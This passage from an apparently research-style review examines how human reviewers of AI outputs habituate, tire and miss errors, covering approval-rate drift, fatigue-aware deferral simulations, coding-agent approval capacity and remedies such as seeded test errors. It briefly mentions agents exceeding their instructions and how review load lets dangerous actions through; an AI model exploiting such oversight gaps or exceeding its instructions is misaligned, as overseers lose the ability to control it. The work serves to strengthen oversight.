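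The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Average comments on the code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. On the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient about all code.

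Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. However, the agents were updated during 2025, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The number of agent reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did. This is some evidence against the better-code explanation, because improvements in the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers at about the same time. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot establish which explanation is right.

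### What carries over to uncertainty flags

Someone still has to decide a flagged case, so distrusting an uncertainty flag can do less harm than distrusting a drug warning.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much the cry-wolf effect depends on the ability to check an alarm. In their four laboratory experiments with 256 people, between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. When they could check each alarm against the underlying data, the effect shrank greatly, although checking took time away from another task. Making the checks more laborious did not bring the effect back, but adding another task changed how people responded.

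Someone reviewing a flagged mammogram or house valuation has the images or records at hand and would normally examine them anyway, so the cry-wolf effect is probably weaker for uncertainty flags than for alarms that people cannot check. It could still appear if reviewers handle flags between other tasks.

Reviewers are more likely to habituate when the screen shows the model's answer with a button to accept it, because the task then resembles a permission prompt.

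Loss of vigilance should carry over almost unchanged to the review of flagged exams. The mammogram readers whose performance declined over 100 films were doing ordinary assigned readings, and reviewers of flagged exams would be doing much the same. A queue of hard cases might tire reviewers sooner than an ordinary mix, or it might hold their attention better.

The effect of rarity depends on what the reviewer is looking for. In the Dutch screening data, cancer was about as common among flagged exams as among the rest, so a radiologist reading flagged exams without the model's answer would see cancer about as often as usual. But a reviewer checking the model's answers is looking for its errors, and at a flag precision of 3% would see one error in about 33 flagged cases.

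### Reviewers at two false-alarm rates

Few experiments have varied the share of false alarms in a review queue and measured the effect on reviewers. Layman and Roden ran the closest one, but they used security alarms, so their results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty flags.

The analysis covered 51 participants, who played junior security analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about accounts with logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass to a senior colleague. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. Nobody told the participants these rates or whether their answers were right.

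| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms caught, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms caught, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in true alarms caught was not statistically significant. With only seven true alarms in the second group's queue, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

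The drop from 80% to 33% was significant, and Layman and Roden interpret it as worse performance, but base rates can explain it. Average overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. Together with the mean detection rates, this implies that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. The second group's escalations were less often correct because it had 43 false alarms to judge instead of 25.

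The different mix of true and false alarms may also explain the extra time. If a true alarm took about 8 seconds to judge and a false one about 24, the mix alone would produce the two averages. Layman and Roden suggest instead that seeing few true alarms made it harder to learn what one looks like. In either case, the participants with more false alarms did not rush. But the sessions lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about how a reviewer would behave after months of working through such a queue.

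### Deferral with a tiring reviewer

Most deferral rules assume that reviewers are equally accurate all day. FALCON, the method of Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, replaces that constant with a curve. Accuracy rises over the first few cases as the reviewer warms up, then declines according to

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where n is the number of cases the person has reviewed in the session, m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, the reviewer starts at 80% and peaks at 95% after five reviews. Accuracy is still above 94% after 50 reviews but falls to 72.5% after 100 and to about 50% after 150.

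If the model has an 80% chance of being right about an image, sending the image to this reviewer would improve the expected result after 50 reviews but worsen it after 100. Each review also leaves the reviewer more tired for later images, so the best choice for one image depends on the images still to come.

FALCON handles this by training a deferral policy with reinforcement learning. The policy receives a reward for each correct final answer, whether from the model or the simulated reviewer. Its inputs are the image and the number of cases the reviewer has handled. The developer sets lower and upper bounds on the review rate, and training penalizes the policy for going outside them. For example, bounds of 55% and 65% give a coverage of about 40%.

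The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier methods of learning to defer, which ignore fatigue. The figures below are accuracies averaged over all levels of coverage, on photographs with 100 possible classes, when each method had trained on the same fatigue pattern as in the test:

| Simulated reviewer | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
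| Tires quickly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON's advantage grew from 0.8 to 5 percentage points as fatigue became more severe. It also had an advantage on fatigue patterns it had not trained on, which matters because an operator will rarely know a reviewer's fatigue curve in advance.

The reviewers were simulated, although mammography data supplied the shape of one test curve. A simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on the number of cases already reviewed, so hard images are no more tiring than easy ones and no more likely to cause mistakes. This is a serious simplification for uncertainty flags, which tend to select cases that people also find hard. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a session, so the results can't show whether breaks help.

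*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simpler curve to estimate how many actions a coding agent should send for approval. The test set has 125 actions, of which Turan labeled 83 as needing approval or blocking. A risk score determines which actions go to a simulated reviewer, who is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable at the 50th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

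| Reviewer's capacity | Best review rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything does worse because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The high percentages also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions and a risk score that does a poor job of separating dangerous actions from harmless ones.

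The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not make the earlier reviews less reliable. Even a reviewer who was only 20% reliable would catch some dangerous actions that would otherwise pass. Sorting by risk is hard when an agent is waiting for permission, but a clinic could sort a day's flagged scans before anyone starts reading them.

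*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulates a user, who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. Changing the assumed strength of this effect changed which prompting policy performed best. An operator therefore needs measurements from real reviewers before using such a model to choose a review rate.

### Remedies

Some evidence from practice supports removing flags that nobody acts on. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the override rate fell after an organization discontinued irrelevant alerts. But the rate can fall without anyone becoming more attentive. Suppose clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They still override 40 of the remaining 50, so the rate falls from 90% to 80%. A better test is whether clinicians accept more of the remaining alerts than they did before.

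The operator should use later outcomes, rather than reviewers' approvals, to decide which uncertainty flags to remove. If tired reviewers approve every case with a certain type of flag, those flags will look useless even when some of them mark real errors.

OpenAI's automated reviewer removes nearly all prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. The software approved 713 of these and rejected seven, and only three led the agent to stop and ask the user. In a test, it rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. The software reduces prompts by replacing human review, so safety depends on the errors it misses.

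Little direct evidence supports caps on the review load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organization should slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. Raising the uncertainty threshold would also keep the load under the cap, but the model would then decide more doubtful cases without human review.

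Load-aware thresholds, which defer fewer cases as a reviewer tires, have worked only in simulations such as FALCON. They also create an uneven standard, because a scan that would get a human reading at 9 a.m. might not get one at 4 p.m. Sending the scan to a fresh reviewer, or holding it until the next day if it can wait, would avoid this.

Tiers of urgency display the most serious alerts more prominently or apply a stricter procedure to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found such tiers feasible for drug alerts, along with requiring a reason for each serious override and using software that learns which alerts to suppress. Feasibility at single sites is weak evidence that any of these measures would reduce fatigue elsewhere. For coding agents, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as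 an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. Rules that always allow a type of command also reduce the number of prompts, but they widen what the agent can do in ways users may not notice.

Grouping lets a reviewer make one decision about several related items. Some coding agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. In the hospital interviews, one doctor wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. A lender could similarly give one analyst all the flagged houses in a district.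 The analyst might spend less time looking up local sales, but one mistaken assumption about the district could then affect every valuation in the group.

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but they have not tested either idea. Long runs also occur by chance. At a flag precision of 3%, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has about a 22% chance of approving the model's answer in all of any 50 consecutive flagged cases.

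Test cases seeded with a known error can separate correct approvals from careless ones. Reid and colleagues recommend adding them to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's swapped command worked this way, and it was far more informative than the 97% approval rate. There is less evidence that seeding improves attention, though it would make errors more common. In a queue of 200 flags with six errors, adding 16 seeded errors would raise the share of errors from 3% to about 10% and add 8% more work.

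Measuring one reviewer's performance takes many seeded cases. If a reviewer catches 27 out of 30 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74% to 97%, which is too wide to detect a gradual decline. The seeded errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. An obvious error is enough to identify reviewers who approve cases automatically, but reviewers who catch it may still miss errors in the ambiguous cases that uncertainty flags tend to select.
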